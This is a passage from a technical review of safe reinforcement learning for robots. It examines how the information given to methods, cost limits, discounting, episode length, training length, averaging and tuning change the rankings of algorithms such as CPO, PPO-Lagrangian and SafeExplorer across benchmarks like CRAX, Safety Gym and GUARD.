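| Backup controller | Rescuing the robot after a bad action | Let the controller take over in the baseline's training too |
| Warm start | Beginning with a policy that already has some skill | Start the baseline from the same weights |
| Recorded data | Learning about danger without new failures | Add it to the baseline's stored experience, or pretrain on it |

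A method can come with a proof of safety if it has enough information. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) assumes exact equations of motion, a formula for the safe set, and a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe. Its method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy to reach that region quickly without leaving the safe set. A second policy then learns the task. At each step, this policy proposes an action, and a filter uses the equations to simulate what the backup policy would do from the current state. If the proposed action might leave the backup policy without a safe route to the region, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that preserves one.

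The proof covers every starting state from which the backup policy reaches the small region in time. Yun and colleagues report 100 per cent safety on two tasks, one of which uses a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Tuning would not give CPO such a guarantee, because it has no equations to check an action in advance. The guarantee depends on the equations being right.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, starts with the set of failure states and some initial data from the environment. It trains several dynamics models on the data and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. It then trains a safety filter entirely inside these models, where failures do no harm, to avoid both failure states and states where the models disagree. The task policy explores with this filter in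 place and collects more data, which makes the models certain about more states and lets the next filter be less restrictive. Eisele and colleagues point out that the filter protects the real system only as far as the models are accurate.

### Safety during training and afterwards

If a robot trains in a simulator, only the finished policy has to be safe, but a robot that learns on real hardware can break during training. Eisele and colleagues define training-time safety as minimising failures during learning, rather than enforcing safety only after deployment, so testing the finished policy doesn't measure it.

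The table of algorithms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no optimality guarantee for CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian, and no safety guarantee either during training or after it. CPO's theorem only bounds the size of a violation, and PPO-Lagrangian reacts only after a violation, so early violations are normal even in a run that ends with a safe policy. By contrast, much of the work on per-step constraints aims to keep the agent safe while it is still learning, for uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

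The simplest measure of training-time safety is the total number of violations, counted over all of training. Dividing total cost by the number of training steps gives the cost rate. Average overshoot measures how far episodes exceed the limit. If training has $K$ episodes and episode $k$ has cost $C_k$, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(C_k-d,\,0).$$

These measures can disagree. Suppose two training runs last 100 episodes each, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The first has a cost of 30 in every episode. The second has a cost of 150 in each of the first 20 episodes and no cost after that. Both have a total cost of 3,000, so they tie on total violations. The average overshoot is 5 in the first run and 25 in the second, so the first looks safer, but only the second ends with a policy that meets the limit.

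Neither total cost nor overshoot depends on how the unsafe steps are spread within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a long violation does more harm than several short ones, and that brief crossings teach the agent more about where the boundary lies. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode $\tau$ in a rollout $D$, let $m_\tau$ be the length of its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and $\ell_\tau$ the length of the episode. Then

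$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{MCC}_D\bigr].$$

In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 30, the ratio is 0.03 if the unsafe steps are consecutive and 0.001 if they are isolated. Eckel and colleagues compute EMCC separately for each third of training because most exploration happens early. They also define a version that averages only the worst share of rollouts, as CVaR does.

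EMCC depends on how many episodes a rollout contains, because it takes the maximum over them. Suppose each episode has a 10 per cent chance of a single violation that lasts half the episode. EMCC is then 0.05 with one episode per rollout and about 0.33 with ten, although the behaviour is the same. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments on a small test environment, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collect ten episodes per training epoch, while the SAC-based methods collect one. If each epoch counts as a rollout, the SAC-based methods have an advantage unrelated to safety.

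The measure also works better for hazards than for falls. A fall that ends the episode is a single unsafe step, so it scores 0.1 at step 10 and 0.001 at step 1,000. A plain count is more useful for failures that end the episode.

### SafeExplorer and its recovery controller

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counts falls during training on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which runs in a vertical plane; the four-legged Ant; and a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. The method uses a recovery controller, trained beforehand with SAC to stand up and stay upright from randomised poses. This controller takes over whenever the robot's height or tilt leaves a safe region, and keeps control until the robot is back inside or has fallen. The region starts small and grows during training.

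PPO assumes that the policy being trained chose every action, but the recovery controller chooses some of them. SafeExplorer therefore applies the PPO policy update only to steps where the policy chose the action. It calculates the value of a rescue directly from the outcome and the value estimate at re-entry. It also trains the policy to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful rescues.

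The next table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs and, for Ant, the average reward. Recovery RL and Safe Legged are earlier methods that Daneshmand and colleagues adapted to use the same recovery controller and safe region.

| Method | Recovery controller | Falls, HalfCheetah | Falls, Ant | Falls, Go1 | Reward, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
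| CPO | No | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | Yes | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Safe Legged, adapted | Yes | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| SafeExplorer | Yes | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer also earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the other two robots. A low fall count should be read alongside the reward, because a robot that barely moves rarely falls. Daneshmand and colleagues also report the number of falls before the reward reaches a set level and stays there. On Ant, SafeExplorer reached and held a reward of 2,250 in every run, after about 24 falls, while none of the five baselines did so in any run.

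Comparing SafeExplorer with the two adapted methods tests the learning rule, since all three have the same controller. The difference is largest on Ant, where the controller is unreliable and 8.7 per cent of its interventions end in a fall. Both adapted methods fell more often there than plain PPO, so a recovery controller is not enough by itself to reduce falls. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian differ from SafeExplorer in both the learning rule and the information they have, so comparing their results with SafeExplorer's can't show which of the two is responsible for a difference.

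### A baseline that fails its own constraint

Daneshmand and colleagues gave CPO and PPO-Lagrangian a cost of 1 for each fall and a limit of 0.05 per episode. Because a fall ends the episode, the average cost is the share of episodes that end in a fall. The table below shows this share near the end of training. The last column shows the same share for SafeExplorer's policy with the recovery controller switched off, from a separate set of ten runs.

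| Robot | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SafeExplorer's policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.103 | 0.326 | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 0.956 | 0.377 | 0.39 |

On Go1, CPO fell in about 96 per cent of episodes, which is a cost of 0.96 against a limit of 0.05. It fell more than twice as often as unconstrained PPO and earned about a tenth of the reward.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian failed to meet a limit that some controllers can satisfy. In another experiment, Daneshmand and colleagues fixed Go1's safe region at half its usual maximum size. The robot fell 390 times in 16 million steps under the combined policy and recovery controller, with a reward of 5,409. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so this is at most 0.024 falls per episode. On Ant, a small fixed region led to only four falls in all of training, with a reward of 990.

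Daneshmand and colleagues say that this failure "is not under-tuning" because both methods met the limit on HalfCheetah, where staying safe is easy, and broke it on the two harder robots. But a poorly tuned method could easily produce the same pattern. They say they did no tuning specific to CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, which ran with a library's default settings plus the limit and a few shared choices. They ran tuning experiments only on the two adapted methods. In those experiments, tuning made a difference, with an increase in Safe Legged's penalty from 1 to 3 roughly halving its falls on Go1.

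A larger batch might help CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. In the listed settings, they collected 2,048 steps per update, or about two full-length episodes, while SafeExplorer collected 8,192. A policy that falls in 5 per cent of its episodes would complete two without a fall 90 per cent of the time, so most updates near the constraint's limit would include no falls. Different settings for PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier might also help. The baselines did have the advantage of normalised observations and rewards, which SafeExplorer lacked.

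Daneshmand and colleagues also tried a more frequent cost signal, with a cost of 1 for every step outside the safe region and a limit of 5 per episode. PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Go1 rose to 4,498, with an average cost of 5.1, just over the limit, but there were still at least 10,208 falls. On Ant, both methods met the new limit, but there were more than 8,000 falls with each. The change in reward shows how much the baseline's performance depends on the setup, which weakens the claim that tuning could not have changed the original result.

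The last column of the table helps show what the recovery controller does. Without it, SafeExplorer's policy on Go1 fell about as often as PPO-Lagrangian's. In the same runs, the policy and controller together fell at most 0.06 times per episode, averaged over training. So on Go1, SafeExplorer fell less often than PPO-Lagrangian at the end of training mainly because it had the controller available. On Ant, the controller had almost stopped intervening by the end of training, and the policy alone fell slightly more often than CPO's but earned more than twice the reward. The controller's contribution on Ant came earlier, when it helped the policy learn.

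This comparison mixes two findings. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, at these settings, violated their constraint on Ant and Go1, and a recovery controller, used correctly, greatly reduces falls. The first finding is not evidence for the second, and neither shows that SafeExplorer would beat a constrained method that had the same controller.

### What it cost to get the controller

Training the recovery controller also caused falls. Daneshmand and colleagues counted 168 for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. If all of them are added to the count for a single SafeExplorer training run, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrinks from a factor of 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 on Ant and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1.

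Adding these falls to the comparison with the constrained baselines reverses the ranking on one robot and widens a gap on another. On Ant, SafeExplorer's total becomes 18,589 falls, 22 times CPO's and five times PPO-Lagrangian's. On HalfCheetah, its total is 183, against 17 for CPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian. SafeExplorer still has the fewest falls only on Go1, with 6,299.

Whether these falls should count depends on where they happen. Daneshmand and colleagues note that the controller can train in a simulator or a protected rig, where falls do little harm, and that many later runs can share it. When these falls are spread over 40 runs, the reduction relative to PPO is 200-fold on HalfCheetah, 29-fold on Ant and 18-fold on Go1. Even then, SafeExplorer's share on Ant would be about 1,300 falls per run, compared with CPO's 838. However, if the simulator is good enough to train the controller,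 the baselines could also train in it.

The controllers took 3 to 10 million extra simulation steps to train. On Go1, SafeExplorer and its controller together used 26 million steps, while each baseline without a controller used 16 million. A comparison at equal total experience on Go1 would give each of those baselines another 10 million steps.

### Giving every method the same start

A warm start is the easiest kind of information to share, because any policy network of the same shape can start from the same weights. Yun and colleagues' comparison includes a warm-started penalty baseline, which reduces the advantage PS2-RL gets from training in two phases. But the two methods still don't have equal information, because the baseline's weights can drift away from safe behaviour as soon as training begins, while PS2-RL uses the equations of motion at every step. The penalty method would need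 the same filter around its policy to match this. Any remaining difference would then come from how PS2-RL trains its policy through the filter.

A fair comparison with Dyna-SAuR gives every method the same initial data and the same set of failure states. Eisele and colleagues report at least 100 times fewer training failures than established baselines on two simulated tasks (walking, and balancing a pole while moving to a goal). The algorithm can be credited with all of this reduction only if the baselines had the same initial data and the count includes any failures that occurred while collecting it.

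Data is harder to share than weights because some baselines can't use it directly. A learner such as SAC can add recordings to its stored experience. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learn from fresh data, so they would first need a separate step to train their policy or cost estimates on the recordings. If the recordings come from a cautious controller, they may contain few failures, and training on them could help the baseline's policy more than its cost estimates.

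A recovery controller can go into a wrapper around the environment. When the robot leaves the safe region, the wrapper runs the controller until the robot is back inside, then returns control to the learner. The learner receives the whole rescue as one long step, discounted by its actual duration, and a fall during the rescue still incurs a cost of 1. PPO-Lagrangian could run in this wrapper with only a small change to its discounting, and it would never treat the controller's actions as its own. Daneshmand and colleagues' comparison is missing this baseline.

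### When the knowledge is the contribution

An author may object that equalising the information removes what the paper proposes. Real robots usually come with some knowledge of their dynamics or a controller that can stop them safely, and ignoring it would be foolish. Daneshmand and colleagues also openly limit their safety results to cases where a recovery controller is already available.

The objection holds when the claim is about a whole system, as with a shielded robot, but it does not explain what caused the improvement. If the knowledge is the contribution, readers most need to know how much it helps, which an ablation can measure. Daneshmand and colleagues ran one on a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, changing only the recovery controller and keeping the learning rule and safe region the same. They first tested each controller on 200 states from which the robot was about to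 fall. With a controller that rescued it from 97 per cent of them, training produced 9,634 falls, compared with 37,954 for PPO without a controller. With controllers that rescued it from 72 and 58 per cent, there were about three times as many falls as with PPO alone. Even with the best controller, reward was 25 per cent lower than PPO's.

SafeExplorer's controller greatly reduced falls on Go1 even when the policy did not imitate its successful rescues, but it helped little on Ant without that imitation. On Go1, the version without imitation fell 926 times, compared with 830 for the full method and 17,458 for PPO. On Ant, it fell 35,481 times, almost as often as PPO, while the full method fell 866 times.

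Neither ablation measures how much the controller would help a constrained method. Measuring that requires comparing PPO-Lagrangian with and without the controller, alongside SafeExplorer and plain PPO, which is equivalent to SafeExplorer when its controller never intervenes. If PPO-Lagrangian with the controller fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer and earned as much reward, most of the published gap would be due to the information the controller provides. If it still fell far more often after comparable tuning, the learning rule would be the better explanation.

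## How the test protocol decides the ranking

Two methods with the same constraint and the same information can still change rank when the test protocol changes. The protocol fixes the cost limit, the discounting, the length of episodes and of training, the averaging, and the rule that turns reward and cost into a rank. *CRAX* is useful for seeing the effect of each choice because Tomilin and colleagues published every method's reward and cost on every task. They trained eight methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 cases. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is below 25, and the safe policy with the highest reward wins the case.

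Four of the eight methods need a short introduction. P3O adds a penalty for exceeding the cost limit and raises the penalty while violations continue. FOCOPS, like CPO, looks for the best policy near the current one that keeps expected cost within the limit. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't. PPO-PID is PPO-Lagrangian with a rule that damps swings in the multiplier.

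| Method | Wins | Safe cases (%) | Average share of best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71 | 0.58 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83 | 0.40 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58 | 0.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96 | 0.55 |
| PPO (no constraint) | 2 | 12 | 0.12 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 79 | 0.48 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50 | 0.39 |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 25 | 0.18 |

The wins and safe percentages are the published totals. The last column, recalculated from the published rewards and costs, gives the mean score over all 24 cases. A safe policy scores its reward divided by the best safe reward in that case, and an unsafe policy scores zero.

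P3O has the most wins, and PPO-Lagrangian ranks first on safety. FOCOPS drops from second place to fourth in the last column because it gets very little reward on most of the walking tasks. Counting wins doesn't capture this, because a narrow loss counts the same as a large one. On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, where a humanoid has to stay under a speed limit, FOCOPS got a reward of 228 and PPO-Lagrangian got 2,443.

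P3O's lead over PPO-Lagrangian in the last column depends on a single case. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. No safe policy earned more than 0.1 there, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. P3O's 0.1 counts as a win and as a full point. Without this case, PPO-Lagrangian leads 0.57 to 0.56.

### The cost limit

PPO has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian, although it was safe in only three of the 24 cases. The cost limit doesn't seem to bind in those three. Tomilin and colleagues point out two of them, both at Level 1: Humanoid Height, where the robot has to stay below a low ceiling, and Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards. PPO's average cost was 20.2 in Humanoid Height and 15.0 in Walker Pathway, so the methods differ only in reward there. At Level 2 of Walker Pathway, PPO again stayed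 under the limit, with a cost of 21.8, and won easily. Without these three cases, PPO has no wins, and P3O's lead over FOCOPS shrinks to seven wins against six.

PPO's cost is only a rough test of whether a limit binds, since PPO may not have found the policy with the highest reward. SAC, also trained without a constraint, exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height at Level 1. On Point Goal at Level 2, FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6, while PPO earned 30.0 with a cost of 97.3. No constraint prevented PPO from learning FOCOPS's policy, so PPO's reward is not an upper bound for the other methods.

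Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35. It adapted to both, and lowering the limit from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. A perfect method could show this pattern or equal changes, but never the reverse. Let $V(d)$ be the best reward available when expected cost may not exceed $d$. An agent could toss a coin before each episode and follow either the best policy for a limit of 15 or the best policy for a limit of 35. Its expected cost would be at most 25, so

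$$V(25)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\bigl(V(15)+V(35)\bigr),\qquad\text{or}\qquad V(25)-V(15)\ \ge\ V(35)-V(25).$$

PPO-Lagrangian's results are therefore what a working method should produce. They can't show whether the ranking changes with the limit, because the other constrained methods were trained only at a limit of 25 and would need new training runs at other limits. PPO and PPOCost don't use the limit in training, so their existing policies can be scored at any limit. At limits of 15, 25 and 35, PPO would be safe in 0, 3 and 3 cases, and PPOCost in 9, 12 and 13.

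### Discounting

A cost of 0.25 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 250 without discounting, but only about 25 with a discount factor of 0.99. An algorithm that limits discounted cost to 25 can therefore reach ten times an undiscounted limit of 25. Dividing the training limit by ten fixes this only if cost is spread evenly over the episode. Twenty-five unsafe steps with a cost of 1 each have a total discounted cost of about 22 at the start of the episode, but about 0.001 at the end. A baseline that will be tested on undiscounted cost should therefore be trained on it too.

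*CRAX* discounts costs in its constraint but not in its reported results. This mismatch probably matters little for most of the constrained methods, because their penalties and multipliers depend on a per-step limit of 25 divided by the episode length, which corresponds to an undiscounted total. Sauté RL is the exception, because it discounts the remaining allowance that it adds to the state.

### Why Sauté RL failed an easier test

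The discounted allowance, the finite penalty and the implementation are all possible reasons for Sauté RL's 18 violations of the average-cost limit. The method's constraint can't explain them, because it is stricter than that limit.

Discounting could explain much of Sauté RL's failure to meet the cost limit. On Humanoid Velocity at Level 1, its average cost was 480.5. If episodes ran for their full 2,000 steps and the cost was spread evenly, it incurred 0.24 per step, which gives a discounted cost of 24. On Point Goal at Level 1, the same conversion turns a cost of 94.0 over 1,000 steps into 9.4. All 18 failures fall below 25 when converted this way. If the code starts the allowance at 25 without rescaling it for the discount, Sauté RL may have met the limit it was given, at least on average.

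A test of different discount factors partly fits this explanation. With a factor of 0.95, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to only 20 after discounting, so an allowance of 25 would hardly ever run out. Sauté RL's costs at that setting were between 84 and 102 on three tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues conclude that it ignored the constraint. With a factor of 0.999, its cost on Point Goal fell to 0.2, but its reward fell to −0.6. A discounted limit of 25 would still permit an undiscounted cost of about 40 at that factor, so discounting doesn't explain why the agent became so cautious that it stopped doing the task.

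The finite penalty also matters, because Sauté RL's guarantee assumes an infinite one. The standard setting replaces the reward with −1 once the allowance is used up. On Point Goal, a penalty of −5 left the cost almost unchanged at 92.8. A penalty of −20 cut the cost to 12.2, but the reward was −11.2. None of the three penalties gave a policy that was both safe and useful.

The rewards in the table may include the penalty. In Reacher Reach, a two-link arm has to reach a target, and the task's reward formula has no negative term. Yet with a penalty of −20, Sauté RL's reported reward was −135.3. If that figure includes the penalty, it understates the task reward that Sauté RL's policies earned.

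Logging each episode's discounted cost next to the undiscounted one would show how much discounting contributes. Until someone does this, the six safe cases out of 24 are evidence about this implementation at these settings, but only weak evidence about the method.

### Episode length

The limit of 25 applies per episode, but episodes in *CRAX* last from 200 steps in Reacher Reach to 2,000 in Point Push, Walker Pathway and Humanoid Velocity. The permitted average cost per step is therefore 0.125 in the shortest episodes and 0.0125 in the longest. This means 25 represents different levels of safety across the benchmark, though a limit ten times stricter per step does not make a task ten times harder, because tasks also differ in what incurs a cost. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a collection of 16 simulated robot tasks, instead gave each environment its own limit and reported cost as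 a multiple of it.

Falls complicate this further because they end an episode early. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. A humanoid that falls after 250 steps reaches that rate with an episode cost of only 6.25. An algorithm that compares average cost per step with this rate would start to penalise the policy, although its episode cost is a quarter of what the test permits.

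This may have happened on Humanoid Height, where PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO all finished with costs between 4.5 and 7.7 at all three levels. At Level 1, the reported episode costs never exceeded the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, so it should have behaved like plain PPO, but it earned a reward of 2,793, against PPO's 5,230. The average length of the training episodes would show whether early falls are the reason. If they are, these methods lost reward because they were held to a stricter constraint than the one in the test.

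### Training length

Every method in *CRAX* trained for 500 million steps. The settings experiments on three of the tasks include runs of 300 million and 500 million steps with the same standard settings, three runs for each. These are the results on Reacher Reach at Level 1:

| Method | Reward, 300 million | Cost, 300 million | Reward, 500 million | Cost, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 112.9 | 24.3 | 120.7 | 24.1 |
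| PPO-PID | 48.8 | 25.4 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 38.0 | 25.6 | 56.8 | 24.0 |
| P3O | 28.9 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 25.4 |

Only FOCOPS was safe after 300 million steps, but PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian were also safe after 500 million. Chance affects averages of three runs, but the two Lagrangian methods would have had very different safety percentages if the test had stopped earlier.

Reward also depends on when training stops. Tomilin and colleagues measured the area under each reward curve, relative to the best final reward on the task. At Level 1, P3O had the highest average, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It also learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. A shorter test would probably favour P3O on reward, though P3O also exceeded the limit most during training. On Humanoid Velocity, all four methods in this comparison except FOCOPS broke the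 limit during training and met it by the end.

Ray and colleagues ran far shorter tests in Safety Gym, training the point and car robots for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million. A baseline that fails after 10 million steps may only need more training. That need is a fair criticism of a method meant for real hardware, but it matters less for one that trains in a fast simulator.

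### Averaging over episodes and runs

Averaging over training runs can hide failures, just as averaging over policy B's episodes does. If five runs end with a cost of 45 and five with a cost of 0, the mean is 22.5 and the method passes, although half of its policies are unsafe. Reporting the share of runs within the limit, as Queeney and Benosman do for RAMU, avoids this problem.

Average costs are also an unreliable way to separate safe from unsafe methods near the limit. PPO-Lagrangian and similar methods steer towards the limit of 25, so a successful run ends with a cost slightly above or below it. Across the 24 cases, the five methods that adapt to the limit produced 33 results within 1 of it, and 13 of those count as unsafe. On Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, and ranked below PPO-Lagrangian, which had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. If episode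 costs have a standard deviation of 25, an average over 1,280 episodes (128 for each of ten runs) has a standard error of 0.7 even without any differences between runs, which is much larger than the 0.2 gap between the two methods' costs.

A small tolerance would change the totals considerably. If the test accepted the same policies up to a cost of 27, the share of safe cases would rise from 58 to 88 per cent for CRPO and from 79 to 100 per cent for PPO-PID. CRPO would have five wins instead of three, and P3O's lead over FOCOPS would shrink to seven wins against six. Sauté RL would still be safe in only six cases, because all its failures have costs above 27. Two of CRPO's failures at the original limit have a reported cost of exactly 25.0. The constraint allows a cost equal to the limit, but the test requires a cost below it.

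### Training episodes and test episodes

An average also depends on which episodes go into it. During training, policies choose actions partly at random to explore. A robot that passes close to a hazard will sometimes stray into it because of this randomness, but might avoid it if the randomness were removed. Gronauer reduced the randomness gradually during training and switched it off for the final test. Tomilin and colleagues describe their results in one place as averages over evaluation episodes and in another as sums from training episodes. Because so many costs are near 25, this ambiguity could affect which policies count as safe.

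Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between training and evaluation results on the operations research tasks in *SafeOR-Gym*, which include scheduling power plants and managing stock in a supply chain. They compared the average from the last round of training with the average of ten evaluation episodes, and called a gap significant if it exceeded both 100 units and 30 per cent.

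P3O had a significant gap in cost in four of eight environments, FOCOPS in three and SAC-Lagrangian in two. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had no reported significant gaps. Seven of the eight environments are deterministic, so randomness in the environment can't be the main cause. The gaps may arise because the policy behaves differently without exploration noise.

The cost limit in these experiments is 25, so a gap of more than 100 is over four times the limit. Smaller gaps can matter just as much. A method with a cost of 20 in training and 110 in evaluation goes from safe to clearly unsafe, but its gap of 90 would not count as significant. Comparing a new method's evaluation results with a baseline's published training curve is therefore unreliable, even when the task and the limit are the same.

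### Safety Gym's rules

The last choice is how to combine reward and cost. Ray and colleagues proposed that any agent that breaks the constraint should rank below every agent that satisfies it. If two agents satisfy it after equal training, one ranks above the other only if it is better on final reward or on cost rate (cost per training step) and no worse on the other measure. To combine environments, they divided each result by PPO's. Their violation score for a policy with cost $J_c$ is

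$$\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}-d)},$$

which is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, relative to PPO's excess. These were the averages over 18 environments in 2019:

| Method | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

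If violations of 0.02 and 0.03 count as close enough to zero, both Lagrangian methods rank above CPO, even though CPO earned more than twice as much reward. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher reward and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate, so neither ranks above the other unless the protocol requires a single ranking.

The ranking rules favor caution, even when it makes the agent useless. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average reward of 0.0 and a violation of 0.02, while CPO had 0.55 and 1.07. PPO-Lagrangian ranks higher, which makes sense if violations are unacceptable. But the rank doesn't show that the robot does nothing, so readers need to see the reward too.

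Safety Gym's violation score prevents a cost far below the limit in one environment from offsetting an excess in another. But it divides by PPO's excess, so it works only on tasks where PPO is clearly unsafe. If the limit is 25 and PPO's cost is 125, a policy with a cost of 30 scores 0.05. If PPO's cost is 26, the same policy scores 5. On a task where PPO stays within the limit, such as Humanoid Height at Level 1, the denominator would be one millionth. Exceeding the limit by 0.1 would then give a score of 100,000, which would dominate any average.

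### GUARD's normalised scores

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares seven safe methods with TRPO on a wider range of robots. All seven build on TRPO and use the same network size and training procedure, which removes one common source of unfairness. The cost limit during training is zero, and the score has no pass mark. The score divides each method's cost and reward by TRPO's, with the reward score capped at 1.

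The score gives credit for partial progress, which is useful when hardly any method reaches zero cost. But it does not show whether a policy is safe, because a score of 0.5 could mean a cost of 5 where TRPO's is 10, or a cost of 100 where TRPO's is 200. And because the score is capped, a method that gets 50 per cent more reward than TRPO scores the same as one that only matches it.

When a result includes negative rewards, Zhao and colleagues shift all rewards up until they are positive before dividing. This makes one method's score depend on the others in the comparison. Suppose TRPO earns 20 and CPO earns 10, so CPO scores 10/20, or 0.5. Adding a method that earns −20 shifts every reward up by about 20, and CPO's score rises to 30/40, or 0.75, although its policy hasn't changed.

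Dividing by TRPO's cost can also make a harder task look safer. Zhao and colleagues replaced fixed hazards with "ghosts", which move towards the robot. They interpret the resulting fall in most methods' normalised costs as safer learning and resilience to the harder constraint, but TRPO's cost also rose. If TRPO's cost doubles from 50 to 100 and another method's rises from 20 to 30, that method's score improves from 0.4 to 0.3 even though the robot gets into danger 50% more often. The lower scores show that the methods' costs fell relative to TRPO's, but not that the robot was safer.

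Averaging can even reverse a conclusion within the same study. Safety Layer and USL correct the policy's proposed action before the robot carries it out. In their overview of the results, Zhao and colleagues describe these two methods as better at reducing cost than CPO and the Lagrangian methods. But when they later average normalised scores by type of method over four selected tasks, the action-correcting methods are the worst on safety and the Lagrangian methods are the best. The choice of robots probably explains the reversal. Action correction works on simple robots such as the drone and the three-joint arm, but it fails on the four-legged Ant, where the effect of an action on cost is harder to predict. Each conclusion is therefore useful only when reported with the robots it applies to.

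### Weighted scores and a known optimum

Ramanujam and colleagues object to combining reward and cost into one fixed score, because it hides the trade-off between them. They first discard every method that another method beats on both reward and cost. They then score the rest with

$$S_w=w\tilde R-(1-w)\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are reward and cost violation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 in each environment, and $w$ is the weight on reward. They try 101 weights from 0 to 1 and call a method the best performer if it wins over the largest part of that range.

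Nobody has to choose a weight in advance, but the rescaling is itself a choice. Suppose three methods have costs of 20, 30 and 1,000 in an environment with a limit of 25. If the score uses these costs, they become 0, 0.01 and 1. The difference between the safe policy at 20 and the unsafe one at 30 almost disappears because the third method did extremely badly. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and favour methods with high reward. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in five environments and was the best performer in three, both the highest counts of any method. CPO met the limit in four, a count only TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded, but was never the best performer.

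Their tasks also offer a better reference than PPO or TRPO, because a conventional optimisation program can compute the highest reward that satisfies every constraint in a deterministic planning problem. They call a method reasonably successful if its reward is within 35 per cent of this optimum and its violation is below 25. No method met this standard in three of the eight environments, although one would still have come first in each under a ranking relative to PPO.

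## Tuning, implementation and number of runs

A comparison between two methods can be unfair even when both have the same constraint, information and test protocol, because the results also depend on each method's learning rate and other settings, its code and the number of training runs averaged. These problems were familiar in ordinary reinforcement learning before most of the current safety benchmarks existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that random seeds, settings and the choice of code could change how standard algorithms compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) showed that averages over a few runs often mislead, and recommended reporting confidence intervals with them.

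### Tuning with two measures

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the author tries several settings and keeps the one with the highest reward. With cost as a second measure, the author also needs a rule for trading the two off, and different rules pick different settings. Tomilin and colleagues tuned PPO-PID on Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards. They changed one setting at a time and trained three runs of 300 million steps for each value. Three plausible rules select three different settings from their results:

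| Rule | Selected setting | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Entropy coefficient 0 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Highest reward with a cost below 25 | Clipping parameter 0.2 | 75.3 | 24.9 |
| Highest value of reward minus cost | Clipping parameter 0.1 | 81.4 | 25.1 |

The entropy coefficient sets the size of the bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration. The clipping parameter sets how far an action's probability can change before further change stops improving PPO's objective.

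Choosing settings by lowest cost favours methods that stay useful when they are cautious, and it can leave a baseline that hardly does the task. Choosing by reward among safe settings favours methods that can keep their cost just under the limit, though with three runs a difference of 0.2 in cost is mostly chance. Choosing by a weighted sum of reward and cost allows a small violation if the reward is high enough.

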